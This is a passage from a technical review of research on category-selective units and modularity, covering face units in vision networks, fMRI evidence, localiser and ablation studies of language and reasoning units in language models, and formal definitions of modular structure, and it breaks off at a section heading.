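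Part of the mismatch is probably because the localiser and the lesions test different abilities. A localiser finds units that distinguish faces from other things. A unit with an activation of 10 for every face and 0 for every other picture has the highest possible FSI, but it carries no information about whose face is shown. A network that has to identify people may depend more on units whose activation varies from face to face, and this variation lowers their d-prime.

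Lado and Dobs also tested whether a linear classifier could identify people from the selected kernels. They took 96 kernels for each measure and used ten photographs of each of 100 people. The classifier did about equally well with all four selections, which suggests that the selected kernels carry similar amounts of information about identity. Because the classifier is a probe, this result doesn't show that the network uses that information. Lado and Dobs don't report a result for 96 randomly chosen kernels. A standard VGG-16 has 512 kernels in this layer, so even a random fifth of them might carry a good deal of the information.

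### Category units without category labels

Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*, asked whether specialised units would appear in a network trained without category labels. They trained AlexNet on ImageNet photographs using Barlow Twins, a method that makes two distorted copies of each photograph. It rewards the network when each number in its output agrees across the two copies and is uncorrelated with the other numbers. The network thus learns to tell photographs apart.

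Prince and colleagues looked for selective units using the pictures that neuroscientists use to find category-selective regions in the brain. The set had 288 pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes, objects and words, and 144 scrambled images. A unit counted as face-selective only if it responded significantly more to faces than to each of the other categories. Every layer had some units selective for faces, bodies, scenes or words, and their share generally increased with depth. These units made up 35.7% of the first fully connected layer. The units' preferences also held for a second set of pictures, which were in colour and showed more varied objects.

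These preferences were reliable but often modest. The average $t$ for face units was 9.3, which corresponds to a d-prime of about 0.8 with 288 pictures in each category. If activations were normally distributed, such a unit would respond more to a random face than to a random picture of something else only about 71% of the time.

The network had no outputs for categories, so Prince and colleagues froze it and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They added a penalty on the size of the weights,

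$$L = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|,$$

which pushes most weights close to zero and makes each class depend on few units. In this *sparse readout*, 85.4% of the weights were smaller than 0.001 in size, compared with 5.4% without the penalty. The correct class was still among the classifier's five best guesses for 61.5% of pictures, less than one percentage point below the result without the penalty. Recognising a class therefore didn't require weights from every unit in the layer, even if many of those units carried some information about it.

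They then set all the face units to zero and measured the change in accuracy for each ImageNet class. They did the same for the body, scene and word units. ImageNet has no classes called "face" or "word", so it was not obvious which classes would lose accuracy.

| Units removed | Classes among the most affected |
|---|---|
| Face | Dog breeds, "seat belt", "cradle" |
| Body | Animals, clothing |
| Scene | Places, large objects |
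| Word | Insects, "padlock", "wallet", "dust jacket" |

Removing the face units lowered accuracy by an average of 53.2 points on the ten classes that depended on them most, while removing the scene units raised it by 2.4 points on the same classes. Prince and colleagues chose these classes using half of the test pictures and measured the changes in accuracy on the other half. Across all 1,000 classes, the changes caused by removing different groups of units were almost uncorrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02.

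This is good evidence that the groups have separate functions, and that a network can develop them without separate tasks. But a label such as "face unit" can be misleading, because it comes from the pictures that the researchers chose for the localiser. In this test, the units contributed mainly to recognising dogs and objects photographed with people.

### What a strong response can predict

Classes that activated a group more strongly before the lesion also lost more accuracy when the group was removed. The correlation between a class's average activation and its change in accuracy was −0.57, averaged over the four groups. The correlation was about as strong when Prince and colleagues lesioned only the most selective 1% of face units in each layer, and close to zero when they lesioned random groups of the same size.

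This relationship follows partly from using zero as the replacement value. If a picture of a bridge leaves the face units at zero, setting them to zero can't affect how the network classifies it. Random groups contain units with many different preferences, so all classes probably activate them to a similar degree. The deficits still show that later layers use the face units' output. But the lesions can't show whether the network also uses a unit's inactivity, for instance as evidence that a picture contains no face. That matters for theories of the brain in which low responses carry information as well as high ones.

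The correlations of −0.57 and −0.29 can both hold because they come from different tests. Prince and colleagues tested which classes depended on a given group of units, while Lado and Dobs tested which kernels mattered for one task, identifying people. A strong response can be a fairly good guide to what a group of units helps with but a poor guide to which of its members matter most. It is even weaker evidence of whether the group detects faces, distinguishes between them, or does something else with pictures that happen to contain them.

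### Face units before any training

Selective units also appear in untrained networks. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) examined the last convolutional layer in 100 copies of AlexNet with random weights. Of the layer's 43,264 units, an average of 250 responded significantly more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. The significance threshold was 0.001, uncorrected for the number of tests, so about 43 units at most would have passed by chance if none had a real preference. The first two layers had very few face units.

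The units responded more to whole faces than to faces cut into pieces and rearranged, so they were not simply reacting to an eye or a patch of skin. They also responded more to new faces than to other objects. Baek and colleagues suggest that random connections in a young brain could likewise produce a rudimentary preference for faces before any visual experience. But the network also had units selective for 39 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, including gazanias, a kind of flower. Classes whose pictures already formed a tight cluster in the layer's activations had more of these units, so faces may stand out partly because they look so much alike.

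To test whether the units were useful, Baek and colleagues trained a classifier to tell faces from other pictures. With 465 face units, it did almost as well as with the entire layer, and much better than with the same number of units that had no preference. But units selective for other categories worked about as well as face units. Baek and colleagues point out that the pictures came from only a few categories, so strong activity in the units for flowers or chairs is enough to show that a picture is not a face.

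The experiment shows that the layer contains information about faces, but not that the face units have a function within the network. The researchers had removed the later layers, whose random weights would not have turned this information into a useful answer anyway. Only the added classifier was trained to use it.

After training on ImageNet with added pictures of faces, networks had fewer face units than before training, but those units were more selective and detected faces better. When the training pictures included no recognisable faces, selectivity and detection both declined. The number of face units is therefore a poor measure of how well a network detects faces.

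Prince and colleagues came to a different conclusion about untrained networks. In the first fully connected layer of an untrained AlexNet, 14.6% of units were selective for one of their four categories, less than half the share after training. The preferences were weaker and did not carry over to the second set of pictures. The two results may differ because this set replaced the pictures in every category, while Baek and colleagues' new sets contained only faces. The two groups also used different tests and studied different layers. Lado and Dobs found that, from the seventh convolutional layer onwards, their selectivity measures agreed with one another less in an untrained network than in a trained one, which is another reason for caution.

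### Face regions in the brain

In the brain, the evidence that a region contributes to recognition comes from injuries and from experiments that briefly disturb the region with magnetic pulses, electric current or drugs. Prince and colleagues count the selective effects of such damage and disturbance among the strongest evidence that category regions are modules.

Lesion studies in people are weaker evidence that a region serves only one category. Ritchie, Wardle and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex*, object that these studies usually test only a few kinds of picture. When researchers systematically test people with prosopagnosia on other kinds of object, problems with faces alone tend to be uncommon. A rare patient such as CK can still show that face and object recognition are separable, but not that the regions found with a localiser mark the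 boundary between them. No lesion study in people can test as many categories as Prince and colleagues did, with 1,000 classes after each lesion.

Ritchie and colleagues accept that regions such as the fusiform face area respond reliably more to faces than to objects, but they argue that this contrast makes a gradual preference look like a category. They examined fMRI responses from three people to pictures of 720 kinds of thing. In a face-selective part of the fusiform gyrus, nine kinds of picture labelled as faces produced a much stronger average response than nine kinds of object, as in a typical localiser study. But when they ranked all 720 kinds by response, there was no gap between faces and the rest, and the ten strongest included animals and body parts as well as faces.

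They propose that these regions represent whatever is relevant to a kind of behaviour, such as dealing with other people or finding a way through a park. A dog on a path may be an obstacle to a jogger and an animal to pet for someone else. On this view, the same visual information should have different effects in their brains.

The missing gap is a good reason not to treat "face-selective" as a sharp category, but it doesn't rule out a specialised function. A system for recognising faces could respond partially to anything that resembles one. Lesions to face units in artificial networks also affect the recognition of some dog breeds, which suggests that these networks have similarly graded preferences. Each fMRI measurement also averages over very many neurons, which can hide sharper preferences in individual cells.

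Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters*, investigated such partial responses by training networks on the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large collection of fMRI responses to photographs. They trained a separate network for each of four brain regions, which respond most strongly to faces, bodies, written words and places respectively. Each network started with random weights and learned to predict the activity of its region's voxels from the photograph alone. On new photographs, the correlation between predicted and actual responses reached about 65% of the maximum that noise in the recordings allowed. These predictions were as good as those from a network trained on ImageNet.

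Khosla and Wehbe then tested which parts of other, labelled photographs activated the simulated voxels. The best match was heads for the face region, people for the body region and signboards for the word region. A match required the area that activated a voxel and the labelled area to overlap by more than 4% of their combined size. That is a low threshold for calling a voxel a head detector, but the agreement with earlier work is still striking.

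The more important test removed every photograph of a region's preferred category from the training data. The resulting networks mostly kept the preference, even though the data for the face region, for example, included no responses to faces. Khosla and Wehbe infer that these regions respond to general visual patterns typical of their preferred category, rather than containing mechanisms specific to it.

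The result shows that a region's weaker responses contain information about its preference, which fits the gradual ranking that Ritchie and colleagues found. It is less convincing evidence about the machinery behind that preference, because even a system that evolved only to recognise faces might respond a little to a round object with two dark spots. A network trained on enough such responses could learn to prefer faces.

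The network that Prince and colleagues trained without labels is separate evidence that general training is enough to produce brain-like preferences. They predicted activity in 11 category-selective brain regions, using small sets of positive weights on the network units that preferred the same category as each region. For one part of the fusiform face area, predicted and actual responses correlated at 0.58, compared with 0.32 for a network trained only to identify people. But the test used 515 photographs of natural scenes, so it mostly measured how a region distinguishes faces from other things. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing one face from another might require training specific to faces.

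Khosla and Wehbe trained a network on voxels from the whole ventral visual stream, the main pathway for recognising objects. The categories that selectively activated the most voxels were faces, bodies, text and food. They found no sign of voxels selective for the thousands of other concepts they checked, which supports the older view that only a few categories have dedicated regions. But Ritchie and colleagues had already questioned the selectivity for food that earlier studies found in the same dataset. This selectivity occurs near areas that respond to tools, perhaps because people handle both food and tools with their hands, so another analysis of the same recordings can't settle what these voxels are selective for.

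Testing their account would require changing what people are trying to do while keeping the pictures the same. Some related evidence comes from studies in which people learned to read alphabets made of pictures of faces or scenes. After this training, those pictures produced stronger responses in left-hemisphere regions associated with reading ordinary words.

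## Locating language and reasoning in language models

Researchers have applied the localiser, first used on brains, to language models to find out whether separate units support grammar, mathematics and reasoning about people. These divisions come from four networks in the human brain. The *language network*, mostly in the frontal and temporal lobes of the left hemisphere, responds more to sentences than to lists of made-up words, and only weakly to music or arithmetic. The *multiple-demand network*, on both sides of the brain, responds more to hard problems than to easy ones, whether they involve words, numbers or positions in space. The *theory-of-mind network*, around the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes and along the midline, supports reasoning about what people believe and want. A *physical-reasoning network* supports judgments about objects, such as whether something will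 float or fall over.

Some of the best evidence that language is separate from reasoning comes from people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. If the damage is confined to the language network, arithmetic, general reasoning and theory of mind remain largely intact, as AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) explain in *The LLM Language Network*. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) uses such evidence to distinguish two kinds of linguistic skill. *Formal competence* is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, and in people it depends on the language network. *Functional competence* is the ability to do things with language, which also takes reasoning, knowledge of the world and an understanding of other people. Hanna and colleagues cite two groups of neuroscientists who dispute this picture, one because it relies so heavily on fMRI and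 the other because they question separating formal from functional language at all.

### Sentences against strings of non-words

AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for a language network in models using the same material that neuroscientists use with people: 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. They recorded the activation of every unit at the output of every layer. LLaMA-3-8B, for example, has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in all. For each unit, they ran a t-test comparing its activation on sentences and non-words. They called the 1% of units with the highest $t$, about 1,300 in LLaMA-3-8B, the model's "language network". These units could come from any layer, whereas earlier comparisons between models and brains had usually used one whole layer.

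AlKhamissi and colleagues then set the language units to zero in ten models with up to 13 billion parameters. Intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Without its language units, Mistral-7B mostly repeated the word "fool", and the other four models in the published examples also produced nonsense. Removing the same number of random units did not change the sentence, except in Gemma-2B, which replaced the dog with a lamb.

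Removing 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on two collections of grammar tests and one of broader language understanding. The effect size (the average change divided by the typical spread of scores) was 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. Models lost much more of their ability to judge whether a sentence was acceptable, or whether its tone was positive, than of their ability to judge whether a passage answered a question.

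The language units also responded to new material much as the human language network does. They were most active for ordinary sentences and less active for scrambled sentences, equations, computer code and "Jabberwocky" sentences, which keep the grammar but replace the content words with invented ones. Random units showed a different pattern.

The evidence from brain recordings is more limited. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the language units to predict fMRI activity in the language networks of people reading. Very small sets of these units, up to 0.0625% of a model, predicted this activity better than random units in both datasets. At 1%, the size used in the main ablation, the difference was not significant in either dataset under a permutation test. Predicting brain activity well is therefore not unique to the units whose removal does so much damage.

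The ablation also fails to reproduce the pattern in aphasia, where people can lose language and still reason. A language model receives every problem as text, so without its language units it can't understand questions about arithmetic or people either. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models did not show this separation between language and reasoning. The experiment shows that the units matter for language, but not whether they also matter for other abilities.

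### Localisers for reasoning and theory of mind

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two other localisers on ten models trained to follow instructions. For the multiple-demand network, they compared 100 hard sums, using numbers between 100 and 200, to 100 easy ones, using numbers up to 20. For theory of mind, they compared ten stories about a person's false belief to ten about an outdated photograph, map or text. Both kinds of story involve a wrong description of the world, but only the false-belief stories require the reader to consider what someone thinks.

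If the first localiser had found a multiple-demand network, removing the units it selected should have lowered performance on hard mathematics problems more than on easy ones, and more than removing random units did. This happened in three of the ten models. In four of the ten, the second localiser found units that mattered especially for theory of mind. All ten models had shown the same pattern for language.

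The localisers themselves may be part of the problem. A rule that takes the top 1% always returns a set of units, even if none has a real preference. With ten stories of each kind, chance would give the top 1% of units a $t$ of about 2.6 or more, which would look significant in a single test. The arithmetic contrast has a different weakness, because it would also select units that respond to three-digit numbers rather than to difficulty.

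Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested both localisers on 11 language models and 5 models that also accept images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters. They removed the 1% of units that each localiser ranked highest and compared the harm with that from removing a random 1%, drawn 15 times for each model, or the 1% with the lowest activation during the task. They used three tests of theory of mind and three that included mathematics.

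Removing the top units did not harm performance significantly more than removing the control units on any of the six tests. On the one purely textual mathematics test, removing the least active units did significantly more harm than removing the top ones. The localisers also did not separate the two abilities, since removing the units picked by the arithmetic localiser did more harm on all three theory-of-mind tests than removing those picked by the theory-of-mind localiser.

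Zeroing the least active units may have done harm because a layer's output can be strongly negative. If "lowest" means most negative, setting such a unit to zero is a large change. But that would not show that the localiser works, since the units it picked still had no special effect. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using a wider range of problems and stories, and looking inside each layer as well as at its output.

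The two studies' results are harder to compare because they scored answers differently. AlKhamissi and colleagues scored the answer to which the model assigned the higher probability. Jamaa and colleagues had the model write its answer, so a model that could no longer follow the instructions would lose marks even if it understood the question. A general drop in scores may therefore have hidden the loss of a specific ability. The difference in scoring is less likely to explain why ablating the arithmetic units consistently did more harm to theory of mind.

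### Outlier units

Hanna and colleagues doubt the interpretation of the localiser results even for language, where the localiser seemed to work. A few units in language models have activations up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer. Just storing those values less precisely can ruin a model, so setting them to zero should be far worse. They argue that a method based on differences in activation tends to select these units because their activations are large. If so, the ablation shows the effect of removing outliers and provides little evidence about language.

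Part of this objection fails because the $t$-statistic does not depend on the scale of a unit's activations. If they were all 20 times larger, the unit's standard deviations and the difference between its means would also be 20 times larger, and $t$ would not change. But an outlier can still enter the top 1% if it differs consistently between sentences and non-words, and random sets are a weak control for damage from a few unusual units. A better test would compare the language units with units that have equally large activations but don't respond more to sentences, or replace the language units' activations with their means instead of zero.

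### Comparing circuits for different tasks

Hanna and colleagues also looked for a language network, by testing whether the circuits for different formal tasks resemble each other more than they resemble those for functional tasks. They defined a circuit as the smallest set of connections between components that is sufficient for a task when every other connection carries activity from a corrupted input. A circuit's *faithfulness* is the share of the model's performance it preserves, measured on the same scale as recovery from an activation patch. They ranked connections with a refined form of attribution patching and added them until faithfulness reached 0.85.

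The study covered five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The five formal tasks included making a verb agree with its subject and forming the plural of an invented noun. The five functional ones included naming a country's capital and keeping track of which box holds which object. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits $C_1$ and $C_2$ by their overlap,

$$\frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{|C_1 \cup C_2|},$$

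the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. They also measured *cross-task faithfulness*, which is how well the circuit for one task performs another.

| Pair of tasks | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on whose circuit it is |

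Measured by overlap, the circuits show almost no sign of a common system for grammar. Circuits for formal tasks overlap only slightly more with each other than with those for functional tasks, and when Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by overlap, the groups mixed formal and functional tasks. However, a difference in size between two circuits limits how high their overlap can be. The circuit for verb agreement had 0.71% of a model's connections and the one for questions about coloured objects had 3.00%, so their overlap could not have exceeded 0.24 even if the larger circuit had contained the smaller.

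Every circuit, whatever the task, included all of the model's MLP blocks. Yet when Hanna and colleagues left out the connections that all circuits had in common, the median overlap fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. The English wording of the functional tasks does not explain the overlap either, since plain arithmetic and a task that required only repeating a random token overlapped with formal tasks about as much (0.09 on average).

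Cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit for one task performs another, supports the distinction between formal and functional tasks better than overlap does. Grouping the tasks by this measure put all the formal tasks together, separate from the functional ones. The separation was clearer when circuits consisted of whole components or single units. Hanna and colleagues take the measure seriously because it gives more weight to the connections that matter most, whereas overlap counts them all equally. But a typical formal circuit recovers only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task, so the parts that formal circuits share are far from enough to perform these tasks.

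### Forty-six tasks in larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) makes the clearest claim for a human-like division. The researchers tested six models, with 24 to 123 billion parameters, on 46 tasks: eight on language, 20 on formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine on physical reasoning and nine on social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to one of the four brain networks.

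Every task consisted of *minimal pairs*, two versions of a problem that differ slightly but have different answers. In a language pair, "The keys on the table" is followed by "are", and "The key on the table" by "is". A formal pair changes 86 + 15 to 86 + 16. In a physical pair, a torch shines on either rough charcoal, which absorbs the light, or a shiny knife, which reflects it. In a social pair, Ali either wins or loses a competition, and the model has to say how he feels.

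Han and colleagues used attribution patching to score each unit inside the MLP blocks at the last token before the answer. A unit scores highly only if it responds differently to the two versions and this difference affects the answer. For each task they kept the top 0.1%, or 1,311 to 2,523 units depending on the model.

Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks from the same domain and 3.0% between tasks from different domains, and it was higher within domains in all six models. A clustering algorithm given only the overlaps recovered most of the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

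Han and colleagues used ablations to test whether the top units for one task mattered for another. While the model worked on a problem from the second task, they set the first task's top units to the values those units would have had for the alternative version of that problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't. They never tested units on the task used to select them, where some drop in accuracy was certain.

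| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost in same domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The difference between own and other domains was significant for language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning. For social reasoning, the overlap was significant but the ablation result was not ($p = 0.074$).

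Formal reasoning strongly affects the overall averages because its 20 tasks make up 190 of the 290 pairs within domains. Nine of the tasks are arithmetic, often the same kind of sum written in digits or in words. If each domain counted equally, the loss of accuracy within domains would be about 19 points instead of 25.9, still much larger than the loss between domains.

In one example, Han and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. After they removed language units, the model got the physics right but made grammatical errors. Removing physical-reasoning units instead left the grammar sound but made the physics wrong. This is only one example, but it shows the dissociation missing from earlier work with localisers, where removing language units left models unable to do anything with text.

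### Controls for size, wording and ablation method

In the first of three main checks, Han and colleagues tested whether the division between domains came from the datasets or the method, in which case it should also appear in GPT-2 small. This model could do the language tasks but did far worse than guessing on the other three domains, because it tended to prefer the same answer for both versions of a problem. Its overlap within domains was 2.7 times its overlap between domains, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6, so GPT-2 showed little separation among the three kinds of reasoning.

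This makes a pure artefact less likely, but GPT-2 is a weak comparison. It has 12 layers with 3,072 of these units each, so its top 0.1% is only about 37 units, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. It also represents the meaning of a text less well than a model hundreds of times its size, so it may fail to separate the domains by either subject matter or reasoning. Large models early in training, before they can solve the problems, would be a closer match.

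Tasks might share units because they share a topic, since physical tasks mention objects and materials while social ones mention people and feelings. As a second check, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures, and compared the clusters with the four domains.

| Basis for clustering | Match with the four domains |
|---|---|
| Overlap of units | 0.78 |
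| Sentence embeddings | 0.39 |
| Word embeddings | 0.36 |
| Shared words | 0.12 |
| The model's own token embeddings | 0.04 |

None of the text measures did as well as the units. Belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after a regression controlled for text similarity, but the effect was much smaller with sentence embeddings (0.14) than with the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47). Sentence embeddings capture meaning best of the four, so an even better measure of meaning might account for more of the overlap.

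The third check was to repeat the ablations in Qwen2.5-32B with two other replacement values, zero and each unit's mean. The table gives the accuracy lost within a domain, in percentage points, with the loss in other domains in brackets.

| Domain | Value from the alternative problem | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 (0.4) | 6.2 (0.6) | 8.5 (0.7) |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 (2.7) | 8.0 (0.6) | 6.2 (0.7) |
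| Physical reasoning | 14.9 (3.6) | 1.8 (0.6) | 3.7 (0.6) |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 (1.5) | 1.9 (0.6) | 1.5 (0.6) |

All three methods show the division between domains, but most of the harm comes from replacing the units' values with those from the alternative problem. Those values point towards the wrong answer, which is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense, and Han and colleagues describe the replacement as actively misleading. When the units only lose their information, the model does physical and social tasks almost as well as before. The units can change the answer, but the model seldom depends on them to get it right, presumably because other units carry the same information.

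### What minimal pairs leave out

Like other forms of patching, this method measures only the effect of what differs between the two versions of a problem. The problems 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 have the same form, so a unit that helps the model to recognise a request for a sum is equally active in both and scores zero, however much the model depends on it. Likewise, the "language units" in this study are the ones that distinguish singular from plural or "himself" from "herself", so they don't include everything the model uses to process a sentence.

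Some of the separation between language and reasoning is therefore built into the method, and the main ablation adds to it. This ablation replaces a unit's activation with its value from the other version of a problem, which changes nothing if the two values are the same. Since both versions of a reasoning problem usually have the same grammar, the swap would leave many language units unchanged. Mean and zero ablation don't have this limitation, and removing language units with them lowered performance in the other domains by at most 0.7 points. So the units that make grammatical choices seem unnecessary for reasoning, at least in the one model tested. These results don't show whether reasoning needs the units that parse the question.

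Brain localisers also cancel out what two conditions share. As Hanna and colleagues point out, visual regions are active whether people read sentences or non-words, so they don't count as part of the language network. But sentences and non-words differ in nearly everything that makes up language, so this contrast picks out something much broader than the contrast between "key" and "keys", which differ in a single feature.

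The token position at which units are scored may also matter. Han and colleagues scored units only at the last token before the answer, and most of the top units were in the middle and late layers, so some may promote particular answers. Units that favour one number over another, for instance, would be useful in every arithmetic task and in none of the social ones. The vocabulary check compared only prompts, so it doesn't rule this out. This can't be the whole explanation, because physical tasks had a high overlap even though their answers ranged from "floats" to "unstable". Rewriting the problems in all four domains so that every answer is "yes" or "no" would be a simple test.

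### How much is shared, and how much like the brain

An overlap of 12.9% is small. If two tasks in the same domain each have 1,000 top units, they share about 229, since 229 is 12.9% of the 1,771 units in at least one of the two sets. More than three quarters of a task's most important units are therefore not among the most important for a typical task in the same domain. Two tasks from different domains share about 58.

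Both numbers are well above chance. Two random sets of 1,000 units from a million would share one unit on average, an overlap of 0.05%, so tasks from different domains overlap about 60 times as much as random sets would. Tasks in the same domain have more in common. Han and colleagues call the units for different domains "largely distinct", but that phrase also describes most pairs of tasks within one domain.

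The contrast also weakens as the definition of an important unit becomes less strict.

| Share of units counted | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 |

Han and colleagues explain that larger sets include less specialised units and also overlap more for purely mathematical reasons. Both points are right, but the first limits the claim of specialisation, which is strongest among the few highest-scoring units. The rest of what a task relies on is shared much more widely. When they ablated the top 5% of units in Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within the domain and by 16.6 points in other domains.

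This partly reconciles the study with that of Hanna and colleagues. Their circuits had to preserve 85% of the model's performance, so their circuits of single units contained far more than 0.1% of the units, and they found little difference in overlap between formal and functional tasks. They also tested smaller models, used fewer tasks, and put every kind of reasoning into one category. Finding out which of these differences matters most would require applying both methods to the same models and tasks.

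The choice of language tasks can also change the answer. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports that several kinds of grammatical agreement draw on the same units. Five of the eight language tasks that Han and colleagues used test agreement, including three versions of agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "these". The overlap they found among language tasks may therefore come largely from the agreement tasks. In the human language network, the same regions respond to both grammar and word meaning, but Hanna and colleagues found no such region in their models.

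The comparison with the brain is also indirect, because Han and colleagues used no brain recordings. They assigned each task to a domain based on what neuroscientists know about the corresponding brain network, and they state that many of the tasks have not been tested in a scanner. The match between clusters and domains shows that the models group tasks roughly as the researchers did. It is reasonable to guess that the brain would group these 46 tasks the same way, especially arithmetic and code, which earlier fMRI studies have linked to the multiple-demand network. The guess is less secure for tasks such as judging whether an action is moral or whether a pottery fragment will dissolve.

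Han and colleagues propose using the overlaps in models to predict which brain network a new task will engage, then testing the prediction with fMRI. The most informative tasks would be those whose wording suggests one domain but whose overlap suggests another, such as a story about people in which the outcome depends on where an object will land.

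## When a network counts as modular, and what makes it so

A network can keep two functions completely separate even though every unit takes part in both. Suppose the earlier two-unit layer gives colour and shape equal weight, so that $A = c + s$ and $B = c - s$, and the network has to report both features. It reads colour from the sign of $A + B$, which equals $2c$, and shape from the sign of $A - B$, which equals $2s$. On a plot with one axis for each unit, colour lies along one diagonal and shape along the other, each at 45 degrees to the axes.

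| Removed | Colour correct | Shape correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| Unit A | 75% | 75% |
| Unit B | 75% | 75% |
| Colour direction, $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 50% | 100% |
| Shape direction, $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$ | 100% | 50% |

If A is set to zero, both answers depend on B alone. B is zero whenever $c$ and $s$ are equal, so the network performs at chance on both features for half of the pictures. Removing B instead does the same harm. A researcher who ablated only units would conclude that the layer has no modules, although it has two, each a single direction.

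### Earlier tests of modularity

Many tests start from units. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which update their activations step by step as input arrives, on many short tasks at once. For each unit $i$ and each pair of tasks, they compared how much the unit's activity varied between trials of one task and between trials of the other:

$$\text{FTV}_i = \frac{\text{Var}_1(h_i) - \text{Var}_2(h_i)}{\text{Var}_1(h_i) + \text{Var}_2(h_i)}.$$

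This *fractional task variance* is 1 for a unit that varies only in the first task, −1 for one that varies only in the second, and 0 for one that varies equally in both. Networks with *softplus* units, a smooth version of ReLU, had clusters of units near the two extremes. Networks with *tanh* units, which squash their summed input to between −1 and 1, did not, and Yang and colleagues concluded that these networks lacked modular structure. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, repeated the comparison for two unrelated tasks and found that 74% of softplus units had a value beyond ±0.5, compared with 30% of tanh units.

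Other tests for modularity use the network's weights. In 2020, Csordás and colleagues looked for functional modules with learned weight masks, which are trainable switches that turn off the weights a task doesn't need. Researchers can then compare which weights stay on for different tasks. In 2021, Hod and colleagues used graph clustering, which treats units as points and weights as links, then searches for groups with many strong links inside and few to the rest of the network. Han and colleagues cite both studies as evidence that modules sometimes emerge from training alone.

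However, a tightly linked group does not necessarily have its own function. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) point out in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that when later researchers trained networks to form such groups, the groups did not reliably become more specialised than those in ordinary networks.

### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues argue that the verdict on tanh networks confuses two claims, that single units are not specialised and that the computation is not modular. They define three levels of modularity that differ in how far researchers may transform a layer before dividing it. Let $h$ be the layer's activations and $Q$ a square matrix. The transformed activations split into three blocks,

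$$z = Qh = [z_1,\ z_2,\ z_{\text{res}}],$$

one for each of two functions and a *residual* for everything else.

At the *unit* level, $Q$ is a permutation, which only reorders the units. At the *orthogonal* level, $Q$ may rotate the activations but must preserve lengths and angles. At the *linear* level, $Q$ may be any invertible matrix whose *condition number* (the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest, across all directions) stays within a limit, so it can also stretch and shear the activations. Each level allows every $Q$ that the previous level allows, so a layer that is modular at the unit level is modular at all three.

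The opening example counts as modular at the orthogonal level and every later level. For a layer that first counts as modular at the linear level, let $A = c + s$ and $B = s$, and let the network read colour from $A - B$ and shape from $B$. Changing the colour moves the activations along $(1,0)$, and changing the shape moves them along $(1,1)$. These directions are not perpendicular, so no rotation can give each feature its own coordinate, but the invertible linear map $z_1 = A - B$, $z_2 = B$ does.

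Researchers have to find $Q$ by training it while the network stays frozen. For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained it together with two linear readouts, $f_1$ and $f_2$, to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{task}}\big(f_1(z_1), y_1\big) + L_{\text{task}}\big(f_2(z_2), y_2\big) + \lambda L_{\text{reg}}.$$

The first two terms reward each block for containing enough information to give the correct answers to its own task, $y_1$ or $y_2$. The last term keeps $Q$ within the chosen family.

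To test the result, they ran the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, and converted the activations back with $Q^{-1}$. Let $\Delta_i^{\text{sel}}$ be the accuracy that task $i$ loses when they remove its own block, and $\Delta_i^{\text{col}}$ the collateral loss when they remove the other task's block. The *double-dissociation index* is

$$\text{DDI} = \max\Big(\min\big(\Delta_1^{\text{sel}}, \Delta_2^{\text{sel}}\big) - \max\big(\Delta_1^{\text{col}}, \Delta_2^{\text{col}}\big),\ 0\Big).$$

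The index subtracts the larger of the two unintended losses from the smaller of the two intended ones, so a strong effect on one task can't make up for a weak effect on the other. In the opening example, the directions score 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and the units score 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. The directions show a perfect double dissociation, but they can't score more than 0.5 because guessing is right half the time. Scores are therefore hard to compare between tasks with different chance accuracy.

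### Recurrent networks

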